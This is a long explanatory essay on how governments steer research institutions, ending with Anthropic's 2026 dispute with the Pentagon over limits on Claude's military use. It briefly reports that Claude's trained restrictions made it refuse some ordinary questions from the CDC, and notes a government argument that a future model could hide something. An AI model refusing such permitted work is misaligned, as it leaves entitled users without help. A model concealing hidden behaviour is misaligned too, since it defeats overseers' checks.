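Separation dealt with secret laboratories, but the American military also paid for open research on campus. Around 1950 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons, provided more than 90 percent of federal money for university research in the physical sciences. Historians have argued about whether this changed what physicists studied.

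Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that military money drew physicists towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use, such as atomic clocks, microwave electronics and masers, the forerunners of lasers. The physicists thought they were using the military to pay for their own research, but Forman believed that the military was mostly using them. In his view, they lost control over the direction of their field while still feeling autonomous.

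In his reply, *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990), Daniel Kevles agreed that physics had become closely tied to national security, especially after the Korean War began in 1950 and defence research budgets roughly doubled. But he objected to the idea that physics had a natural course and that the military had diverted it. He argued that physics is whatever physicists do, and that every patron influences it. The military also supported fields with no obvious use in weapons, including much of particle physics, and senior physicists helped to shape defence policy as advisers.

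The maser fits both accounts. Charles Townes had military funding at Columbia University and was leading a Navy committee on very short radio waves when he thought of the maser in 1951. The Navy had its own uses for such waves, but Townes wanted them to study molecules, and nobody ordered him to build a maser.

Kevles is right that nobody can say what physics would have looked like without this money. But Forman's concern doesn't really depend on physics having a natural course. Independence also means being able to change direction, and a field that gets nearly all its federal money from two agencies with military missions can't easily do so, even if each physicist is free to turn down a grant. This is a reason to worry about the kind of voluntary participation Karlsruhe promises. A group of German disarmament researchers, quoted by Altmann and colleagues, similarly warns that without civil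 clauses, individual scientists would have to decide alone while grants and careers increasingly favoured military work.

### Can anyone still tell civilian from military?

The most common objection to civil clauses is that they rely on a distinction between civilian and military research that no longer exists. Theobald gives the example of a thermal camera on a drone, which can find people lost in a forest or soldiers to attack. Cramer would drop the term "dual use", because essentially all new knowledge has several uses and the intentions behind it make no difference to its effects.

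Stefan Stache, a trade union representative in Kassel's senate, replied that civilian goods have always had military uses and that research should be judged by its purpose. The university can often check this quite easily by asking who is paying, who wrote the requirements and whether the researchers may publish. By these tests, the thermal camera is military if the army ordered it, but not if a rescue service did. Haber's search for a new antifreeze in 1914 was ordinary chemistry, but its purpose was to free toluene for explosives.

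The tests can fail when an institute hides who is paying, as the Max Planck Society tried to do with Defence Ministry money in 1956. A civil clause can stop an institute from working for an army, but neither the clause nor the tests can prevent military use of its research later. Supporters of civil clauses weaken their case when they promise more than this.

### Does defence research have to happen at universities?

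Rieck objects mainly on principle, arguing that the German armed forces are a constitutional institution of a democracy and that a general refusal to work with them expresses deep distrust of the state. Rieck would reverse the burden of proof, so that a university could restrict a particular project if it had evidence of harm but could not rule out all military research in advance. Johann-Dietrich Wörner, president of the engineering academy acatech, would let universities choose whether to do military research, but would limit it to defence and exclude strategic offensive weapons.

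This objection is much stronger in a democracy that fears an attack than it would have been in 1933. But a country that needs defence research doesn't need every institute to do it. Germany already has the German Aerospace Centre and the Fraunhofer Society, which receives about 130 million euros a year for defence research. In February 2025 Jürgen Beyerer, who chairs Fraunhofer's defence segment, said that this funding had not grown in recent years, which suggests that civil clauses were not the main obstacle. Rieck also finds that universities do little military research and thinks that abolishing the clauses would have an effect only in the longer term, mainly through the training of experts.

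The argument for bringing universities in is stronger if defence budgets for research rise and the specialised institutes run short of people or ideas. Universities have expertise in almost every field, and they train the staff Fraunhofer hires. The case-by-case review that Rieck proposes would let them contribute. But an institute would have to defend each refusal separately, often against its own researchers and a prospective funder.

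Glazov suggests putting any new military research at dedicated sites in less populated areas. This would keep DESY civilian and still let the government have its research. But as with the Draper Laboratory, the government would then decide how much weapons research to do, and the scientists at DESY would have no more say in it than anyone else.

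## How do governments take control of public research institutes in peacetime?

A civil clause gives little protection if the government can restructure the institute. Governments seldom need force to do this to a public institute, because they pay its running costs, write its founding law and often own its buildings. They can attach conditions to the next grant, choose or veto the institute's leaders, take over its property, or pass a statute that replaces it with another organisation. A grant condition is the quickest method because it needs only a letter. A statute needs a parliamentary majority, but it can change the leadership, property and organisation all at once.

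Ministers who take control of public research institutes can usually make a reasonable argument that voters pay for the research and elect governments to decide what public money is for. So a minister who asks an institute to work on something new hasn't necessarily taken control of it.

### Sakharov and the secret ballot

The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran many of the country's best research institutes, entirely on state money. Its full members, the academicians, held their titles for life and elected new members by secret ballot, which was unusual in a one-party state.

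The secret ballot did not protect the Academy when the government first seriously challenged it. In the late 1920s the Communist Party enlarged the Academy to make room for its own candidates. In January 1929 the academicians elected most of them but voted down three. Officials and newspapers then threatened the Academy, which voted again within weeks and let all three in. The ballot hid how each member voted but not the result, so the government could still threaten the members as a group. Later that year the political police began to arrest the Academy's staff.

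The academicians were bolder after Stalin's death. In June 1964 they refused to elect Nikolai Nuzhdin, an ally of Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose attack on genetics the government supported. The physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against Nuzhdin at the meeting. Nikita Khrushchev was furious and talked of breaking up the Academy, but he fell from power that October.

Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and was elected to the Academy of Sciences in 1953, at 32. By the 1970s he was the country's best-known dissident. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities stripped him of his state honours and exiled him without trial to the closed city of Gorky. He remained an academician because only the Academy's members could expel him, by secret ballot, and the leadership could not be sure of winning the vote. He also kept his stipend and his post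 at the Lebedev Physical Institute in Moscow, and colleagues from the institute travelled to Gorky to discuss physics with him. He returned to Moscow in December 1986.

The secret ballot therefore protected Sakharov's membership and part of his income, but not his freedom. It didn't guarantee much support from his colleagues either. Forty academicians had signed a public letter against him in 1973, though the authorities could see who refused to sign and could not have seen who voted for him in a secret ballot. No vote on expelling him was ever held, so nobody knows how it would have gone.

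In 2013 the Russian government took control of the Russian Academy of Sciences' institutes without interfering in the Academy's elections. That June, with almost no warning, it presented a bill to merge the Academy with the academies of medicine and agriculture and transfer their institutes and property to a new federal agency. It argued that the Academy was inefficient and that scientists should not be managing real estate. Scientists protested in the streets, and dozens of academicians declared that they would not join the merged body. Parliament softened the bill but kept the transfer, and President Vladimir Putin signed the law in September.

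The agency took over about a thousand institutes. A new Ministry of Science and Higher Education absorbed it in 2018 and has run the institutes since. In 2017, all three candidates for president of the Academy withdrew just before the vote, and parliament then gave the government the right to approve candidates. The academicians still vote in secret, but only for people the government has accepted. The secret ballot had protected one member, Sakharov, quite well, but it could not protect the institutes because the Academy's members had never had the final say over who owned or funded them.

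### How Hungary separated its institutes and began to give them back

The Hungarian Academy of Sciences lost control of its research institutes to the government in 2019. Viktor Orbán's government wanted research to do more for the economy, and in 2018 its innovation ministry took over the Academy's research budget. Early in 2019 the ministry withheld the institutes' operating money while negotiating over their future. That summer parliament passed a law that moved the institutes into a separate network and gave the minister's nominees half of the ordinary seats on its board. The Academy says it lost 15 institutes and 5,000 staff. Employees formed a protest group, the Forum of Academic Employees, and demonstrated in Budapest, but the government had enough votes in parliament to pass the law.

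The Hungarian Academy of Sciences still owned buildings that the institutes used, and it sold them to the government after further legislation at the end of 2024. The state also moved four centres for the humanities and social sciences from the research network, by then called HUN-REN, to Eötvös Loránd University. The Academy's presidium complained of "unjustified haste" and offered to take the centres itself. In October 2025 HUN-REN became an independent organisation with a special legal status, under a governing board with the founder's rights, which are broadly the powers of an owner.

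The government's best argument was increased funding. In December 2025 HUN-REN signed a 25-year framework agreement with the state, under which the state promised 76.8 billion forints for 2026 and 89.3 billion a year from 2027, half of it tied to performance. HUN-REN's leaders later said the 2026 sum was nearly double the 2024 level and more than four times what the institutes had received when they left the Academy. In *The Advance Of Hungarian Science Is Unstoppable* (2025), an interview in the pro-government newspaper Magyar Nemzet, the minister responsible for science described the agreement as "genuine autonomy" and as research in the interest of the Hungarian nation.

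The extra money, though real, isn't evidence of autonomy, because the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's income also rose quickly after 1936 while the state's control over it grew. The Wigner Research Centre for Physics, one of the HUN-REN institutes, said in its *Statement on the Future of the HUN-REN Hungarian Research Network* that the law creating HUN-REN reflected the principle of researchers' self-government "only marginally".

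The 25-year agreement, which might have protected the network from the next government, was tested within months, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party replaced Orbán's Fidesz in the spring of 2026. In May the new science minister, Zoltán Tanács, publicly called on HUN-REN's president and chief executive to resign. Both left "by mutual agreement" on 21 October, according to *Újra az MTA-hoz kerülhet a kutatóhálózat, a HUN-REN neve is megváltozik* (Német, 2026), and the mathematician András Stipsicz became interim president the next day.

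The new government wants to return the institutes to the Academy. In a joint statement with the ministry, the Hungarian Academy of Sciences (2026) announced that it would receive the founder's rights directly. Even a brief transfer to the state could have put European Union grants at risk, so the need for outside money helped to prevent the ministry from receiving those rights. The four centres at the university would return too. The ministry put funding for 2026 at 85 billion forints and plans 90.8 billion for 2027, so the move doesn't seem to be reducing the institutes' budgets.

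The government published its draft law on 13 November and opened a public consultation until the 21st, but it had already submitted the bill to parliament by the evening of the 17th (Ancsy (2026), in *Benyújtották a tudományos kutatóhálózat kapcsolatos törvények módosítását a parlamentnek*). Viktor Lőrincz, who leads the employees' forum, told Tari (2026), in *„Ahogy a Fidesz csinálta korábban*, that the government was acting as Fidesz used to, "by force". In July the forum's vice-president, László Péter, had been pleased by the plan but worried that staff would again have very little time to discuss it (F. Szabó (2026), in *Vissza az MTA-hoz*).

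These complaints come from people who wanted the institutes back in the Academy, and their objection to the method is sensible. Once again, a minister has pushed out a research network's leaders and is rushing a statute through, this time for a purpose most of the staff support. If the bill passes, the Academy will hold the founder's rights, but another majority could take them away as quickly as parliament did in 2019. Stipsicz points out that the new model is not a return to the old one, and expects it to be more independent. The bill does change how the network is run, for example by abolishing the post of chief executive (Grica, 2026, *Magyar Tudományos Akadémia Kutatóhálózat néven működik tovább a HUN-REN*).

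### The Science Council of Japan and military research

The Science Council of Japan represents the country's scientists and advises the government but has no laboratories, so a government that controlled it would mostly gain influence over what scientists say in public. The Council began work in 1949, declared in 1950 that it would never take part in research for war, and repeated this in 1967. The Council's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) traces both declarations to remorse over scientists' part in the Second World War.

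The Council issued its 2017 statement because the Defence Ministry had started in 2015 to offer universities grants for research with possible military uses. The statement reaffirmed the Council's two earlier declarations and warned that research for military security was in tension with academic freedom, partly because officials would be closely involved in the projects. It worked rather like a civil clause without legal force. Universities remained free to apply for the grants, but many became more cautious about them.

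In October 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the Science Council of Japan's 105 nominees. The law required the prime minister to appoint members on the Council's recommendation, and earlier governments had described this as a formality. Suga never gave specific reasons. All six worked in the humanities, law or social sciences. Japan Press Weekly, which is close to the Japanese Communist Party, reports that they had criticised the government's security legislation. This makes a political motive plausible, but there is no direct evidence that the Council's statements on military research were the reason.

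Suga's successor, Fumio Kishida, did not appoint the six either. His government drafted an amendment to the Council's law but dropped it after protests in Japan and abroad. Critics thought the amendment would give the prime minister more influence over the Council's membership. In March 2025 the next government, under Shigeru Ishiba, introduced a bill to replace the Council with a new public corporation. The bill passed on 11 June with the votes of the ruling coalition and one opposition party, Nippon Ishin no Kai, The Japan Times reported.

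The new law gives up the very power that Suga had used. The Science Council of Japan's own comparison shows the main changes:

| | Before | From October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | State body | Corporation founded by the state |
| Members | 210, retiring at 70 | 250, retiring at 75 |
| Who appoints them | Prime minister | The Council itself |
| Money | The state pays the costs | The state grants what it considers necessary |

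In exchange, the government gets new ways to monitor the Council. According to Japanese Law Translation's *Summary of the Science Council of Japan Bill*, the prime minister appoints the auditors, and a committee in the Cabinet Office comments on the Council's self-evaluations. The Council must also draw up six-year plans, and a committee of non-members advises on how it selects its members. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Science Council of Japan* (1948), the founding law, gave the Council the mission of contributing to "the peaceful revitalization of Japan". The official summary lists the new purposes as academic progress and solving social problems.

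Supporters of the reform argued that the Council could not expect both public money and complete freedom from the public's representatives. The Japan News editorial *Science Council of Japan's Reform* (2024) called this expectation "unacceptable" and suggested that the Council could instead stop relying on the government altogether. The government argued that separate legal status would make the Council more independent, which was a reasonable claim about appointments.

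Akira Mori, a Council member, feared the opposite, arguing in Times Higher Education's *Japan science council reforms threaten autonomy, say members* that the Council might have to watch the government's wishes more closely to secure its budget. This effect seems more important, because refusing to appoint six named scholars caused a scandal that lasted for years, whereas a slightly smaller subsidy would probably attract little notice and could be explained in many ways.

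The Science Council of Japan asked for amendments to the law and got none. Its president, Mamoru Mitsuishi, expressed "deep regret" in a Council statement, and six former presidents jointly criticised the law, according to Japan Press Weekly (2025). In response to the protests, parliamentary committees passed non-binding resolutions telling the government to respect the Council's independence and explain the refusals of 2020.

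The law set 1 October 2026 for the changeover. Mitsuishi consulted the head of another academy and a member of the government's science policy council, then chose a committee to select the first intake of 125 members. Universities, learned societies, business groups and others sent 855 recommendations (Mitsuishi, in *法人化に向けた検討状況*). The other 105 members stay on from the old Council until 2029, which should provide some continuity. The declarations against military research remain on record, and the Council's independence will be tested more clearly if it wants to repeat them while asking the government for a larger subsidy.

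### A minister's letter to the Alan Turing Institute

Japan needed a statute to change the Council. Britain redirected its national AI institute with a letter.

Five universities and a public research council founded the Alan Turing Institute in London in 2015. It is a charity, so its trustees have a legal duty to pursue its charitable purposes and can't simply carry out a minister's policy. But it depended on public money. In 2024 the government's research funding body awarded it £100 million over five years.

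In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute's trustees. He asked the institute to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). Sovereign capabilities are technologies that Britain can control itself. Kyle also wanted the institute's other research to change. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes a passage saying that the institute's "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus.

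Kyle also wanted leaders who suited the new purpose. He suggested overhauling the leadership team, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. He did not name anyone, whereas the ministry that took over Haber's institute in 1933 and 1935 chose the directors itself. But he made future funding conditional on the institute adopting his plans, as National Technology News' *Tech minister tells Turing Institute to ‘shift focus towards defence and security’* also reported. Trustees who read the letter could infer that the institute might lose funding if they kept the old leaders and programme.

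The resistance came from staff. Some said that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding, and a group complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The complaint also described a "toxic internal culture", and more than 90 staff had signed a letter in December 2024 saying that they had lost confidence in the institute's leaders. It was harder for the institute to resist because the minister and many of the staff both wanted changes in its leadership, though for different reasons.

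The institute gave in within six weeks. On 15 August Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Innes announced her resignation in September.

### Was the institute failing?

The first of the government's two arguments was that the institute had performed badly. Researchers and former staff had complained for years that it did little for British AI and had failed to prepare the government for major developments in the field. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) made this case, and dismissed the staff complaint as the work of people whose projects the institute had cut. Critics often pointed out that the institute had done little work before 2022 on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Some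 wanted to close it. Kyle accepted that the institute was independent, but told it to focus on "delivering value for money for citizens" (The Stack, *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty*).

This was a serious criticism that a public funder had a duty to consider. British universities can study AI in medicine or climate science without a national institute, so the institute needed to offer something they could not. Secret defence work is a reasonable candidate, since it requires security clearances and protected buildings that few university departments have.

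Second, the government argued that Britain needed the research. Russia's war in Ukraine had made AI important on the battlefield, and European countries were raising their defence budgets. The institute already had a defence and security programme, and in November 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that the reforms would build on its strengths (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025)).

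The two arguments support different remedies. If an institute is badly run, the obvious remedy is better management, stricter reviews or closure. A badly run institute won't necessarily do defence research any better than it did health research. The need for defence research does justify a change of subject, but the government could have met it by paying for a new programme while keeping the old ones. By combining the two arguments, Kyle got most of an existing research institute turned towards security, which neither argument supports very well alone.

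The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires British ministers to have regard to the Haldane principle when they fund or direct the national research funding body. Under this principle, decisions on individual research proposals are best made by evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example through peer review. Ministers may set broad priorities, and much of Kyle's letter did that. His demand to reorient existing work came closer to breaching the principle, because somebody then had to end particular projects for reasons other than their quality. But the requirement applies to ministers' dealings with the funding body, so it gave little protection to a charity that received the body's grants.

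### What changed at the Turing

The institute closed, completed or transferred 78 projects, but kept some work on health and the environment. It had begun to focus on fewer subjects in 2024, and redundancies were already under way when Kyle wrote, so not all of these changes resulted from his letter. It is hard to say how many of the 78 projects would have continued without it.

By October 2026 the institute had a new chief executive, George Williamson. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports his public argument that Britain needs its own AI because other countries could cut off the systems it now uses. He was taking an independent position towards American companies, but one very close to what Kyle had asked for. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found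 "positive progress" on value for money and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory.

The review supports the government's claim that the institute needed reform and could benefit from it. It can't show whether changing the subject of research was a good idea, because the improvement may have come from better management.

The institute remains a charity with its own trustees, and nobody has taken over its daily work as the German army did at Haber's institute. But a minister in effect set its main purpose and helped bring about a change of leadership, and staff lost projects as a result. Calling this full capture would be misleading, because the trustees might have kept some of the institute open with money from universities and companies, and they may have thought Kyle was right about defence. They had little chance to find out how much freedom they had, though, because the largest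 funder had announced its conditions in advance and no other funder of similar size was available.

### Renaming the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Both institutes were part of government, so their governments could redirect them without having to persuade any trustees.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It still tests advanced models. *Letter AI Security Institute*, a 2025 letter to Parliament, describes joint research with the Home Office on crime and close work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory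 on the dual-use abilities of AI. Some of this work began before the renaming, so the renaming changed the institute's emphasis more than its methods.

The American institute belonged to a standards agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as an end to using safety as a pretext for regulation. The centre remained responsible for testing companies' models under voluntary agreements, mainly for national security risks. It was also told to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

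This testing still had value after the focus shifted to security, since a model that helps people build biological weapons is dangerous under either name. But an office inside a ministry has to study the risks the government chooses. Neither institute had voting members, a charter or a separate board, and neither government needed to threaten its institute's budget.

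## What happens when an AI company refuses a military demand?

Unlike the British and American testing institutes, a private AI company has other customers and chooses its own executives, so it has more freedom to refuse its government. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. The government then tried to cut the company off from all federal agencies and from every firm that supplies the armed forces.

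### Two limits on Claude

Anthropic had worked for the military well before the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

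Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses a target and attacks it without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or switch it off after delivery.

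In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each ban. He said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI enabled things that existing law "was not written to address". A manufacturer is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable, but it has no special authority on whether a country's surveillance laws are good enough.

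Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this account, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a supplier could write such limits into a contract. They may also have disagreed about what counts as mass surveillance, since Anthropic was worried about surveillance that the law might allow.

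### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts. Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon then got worse because of the 3 January operation in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a software company that supplies the Pentagon, about its technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that this made the Pentagon doubt whether Claude would keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to how it had used Claude in the operation.

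Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The California court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

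Anthropic refused on 26 February, writing that it could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it.

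Michael and Amodei were still exchanging draft contracts. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here", but they never reached an agreement.

### What a designation does

Congress created these designations to keep spies and saboteurs out of government computer systems. The designation of Anthropic was the first of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth used two laws at once:

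| | Law of 2010 (section 3252) | Law of 2018 (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Which court decides | Federal district court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September) |

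The US government had issued only one earlier order under the 2018 law, against the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis in September 2025, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Either law lets the Pentagon refuse to buy from the company and stop contractors from using the company's products in certain Pentagon work. The designations were much narrower than Hegseth's post. The California court found nothing in the 2010 law that let Hegseth forbid unrelated business between Anthropic and military contractors. Government lawyers conceded that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

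But companies had to react before anyone had settled these questions. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown that spring, but this is weak evidence because a judge had suspended most of the measures by then.

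### Why did two courts disagree?

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government-wide ban and the 2010-law designation on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the military's need for AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

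On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years without calling them a danger. The government had also gone on to discuss working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the company was using for cyber defence, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

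Michael had mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government stopped defending this claim after the company showed that it had no access to models it had delivered. The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but nobody can fully inspect how such a model works.

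The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The best-documented case was fairly harmless: the ordinary commercial version refused to answer some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

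The majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. The law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, because in its view the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words like "sabotage" and therefore means something deceptive, and that openly enforcing a contract is not deceptive.

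The rulings conflict less than they seem. Lin judged the President's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2010 law. The appeals court judged only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a broader law, and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. The evidence of retaliation is very strong for the ban and the boycott, because the ban applied even to a housing agency and the boycott to contractors' unrelated business, which had little to do with battlefield software. The evidence is somewhat weaker for the Pentagon's own purchases, because a military may have good reasons not to depend on a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

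The appeals ruling is a problem because it could cover many other companies. Every company that makes models like Claude trains restrictions into them, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. If training a model counts as manipulating it, the Secretary of War can probably choose which AI company to designate. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats.

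On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the judges will probably agree, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in late November, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in force. The August ruling protects Anthropic from the wider measures, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

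### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The Pentagon still had Claude because its six-month phase-out was only beginning. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system that Palantir supplies, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

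One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so it is not publicly known whether Claude processed any information about the school, or whether better software or more careful officers would have prevented the strike.

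In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision on a strike, but that he too did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). His answer is consistent with Anthropic's statement in court that it cannot see the military's prompts.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have ruled out this use of Claude, because the targets were in a foreign country and, according to the Pentagon, people approved the strikes. A rule that requires a human decision does little to determine how much time that person has or how far they trust the software. Anthropic was willing to lose its Pentagon work over two uses that the Pentagon said it did not want, while Claude was reportedly already being used in a way that may have contributed to many deaths. The limits covered only a small part of what an army can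 do with a general-purpose model, though this doesn't make them pointless.

### How long did Google's pledge last?

Maven had already caused a dispute at Google. In 2018 Google was supplying the project with software that recognised objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that breaks international norms, but said it would continue to work with the armed forces in other areas.

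The Google staff campaign against Maven is probably the clearest success of a staff protest against military AI. Google was short of AI engineers, who could easily find other jobs, and the contract was a very small part of its business. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, credit the campaign with slowing Google's move towards the military. The campaign did not stop Maven, which continued with other companies and grew into the system used in Iran. MIT's separation from the Draper Laboratory had a similar result.

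In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google's executives could change the principles on their own, whereas CERN's ban on military work can change only if every member state agrees.

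Staff had less influence by then. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. At the end of 2025 its Gemini models were the first on GenAI.mil, the platform that Anthropic had been discussing with the Pentagon.

Microsoft's staff had more success with a narrower demand. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit that had stored surveillance data on Palestinians. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia say a workers' campaign helped force this decision. But journalists had exposed the arrangement, and Microsoft might have done little without their report.

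### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, changed its policy on military use without a public fight. Until January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted these words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. In June 2025, it received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon said it would break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would supply the Pentagon's classified systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just replaced his company, and outsiders could not check the full contract. Within days, after public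 criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance.

The important difference is that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses. Altman said that existing law and policy already reflected the two principles. This probably made the agreement possible, but a limit that depends on current law gives less protection if the law changes or the government reads it differently.

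Some employees objected in public. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, and 38 people from large AI companies supported Anthropic in the California case. The California judge cited the latter group's warning that the government's measures would discourage open debate among AI experts. Their employers kept working with the Pentagon. OpenAI staff may have helped bring about the company's new surveillance wording, but their influence is hard to judge because much of the criticism came from outside the company.

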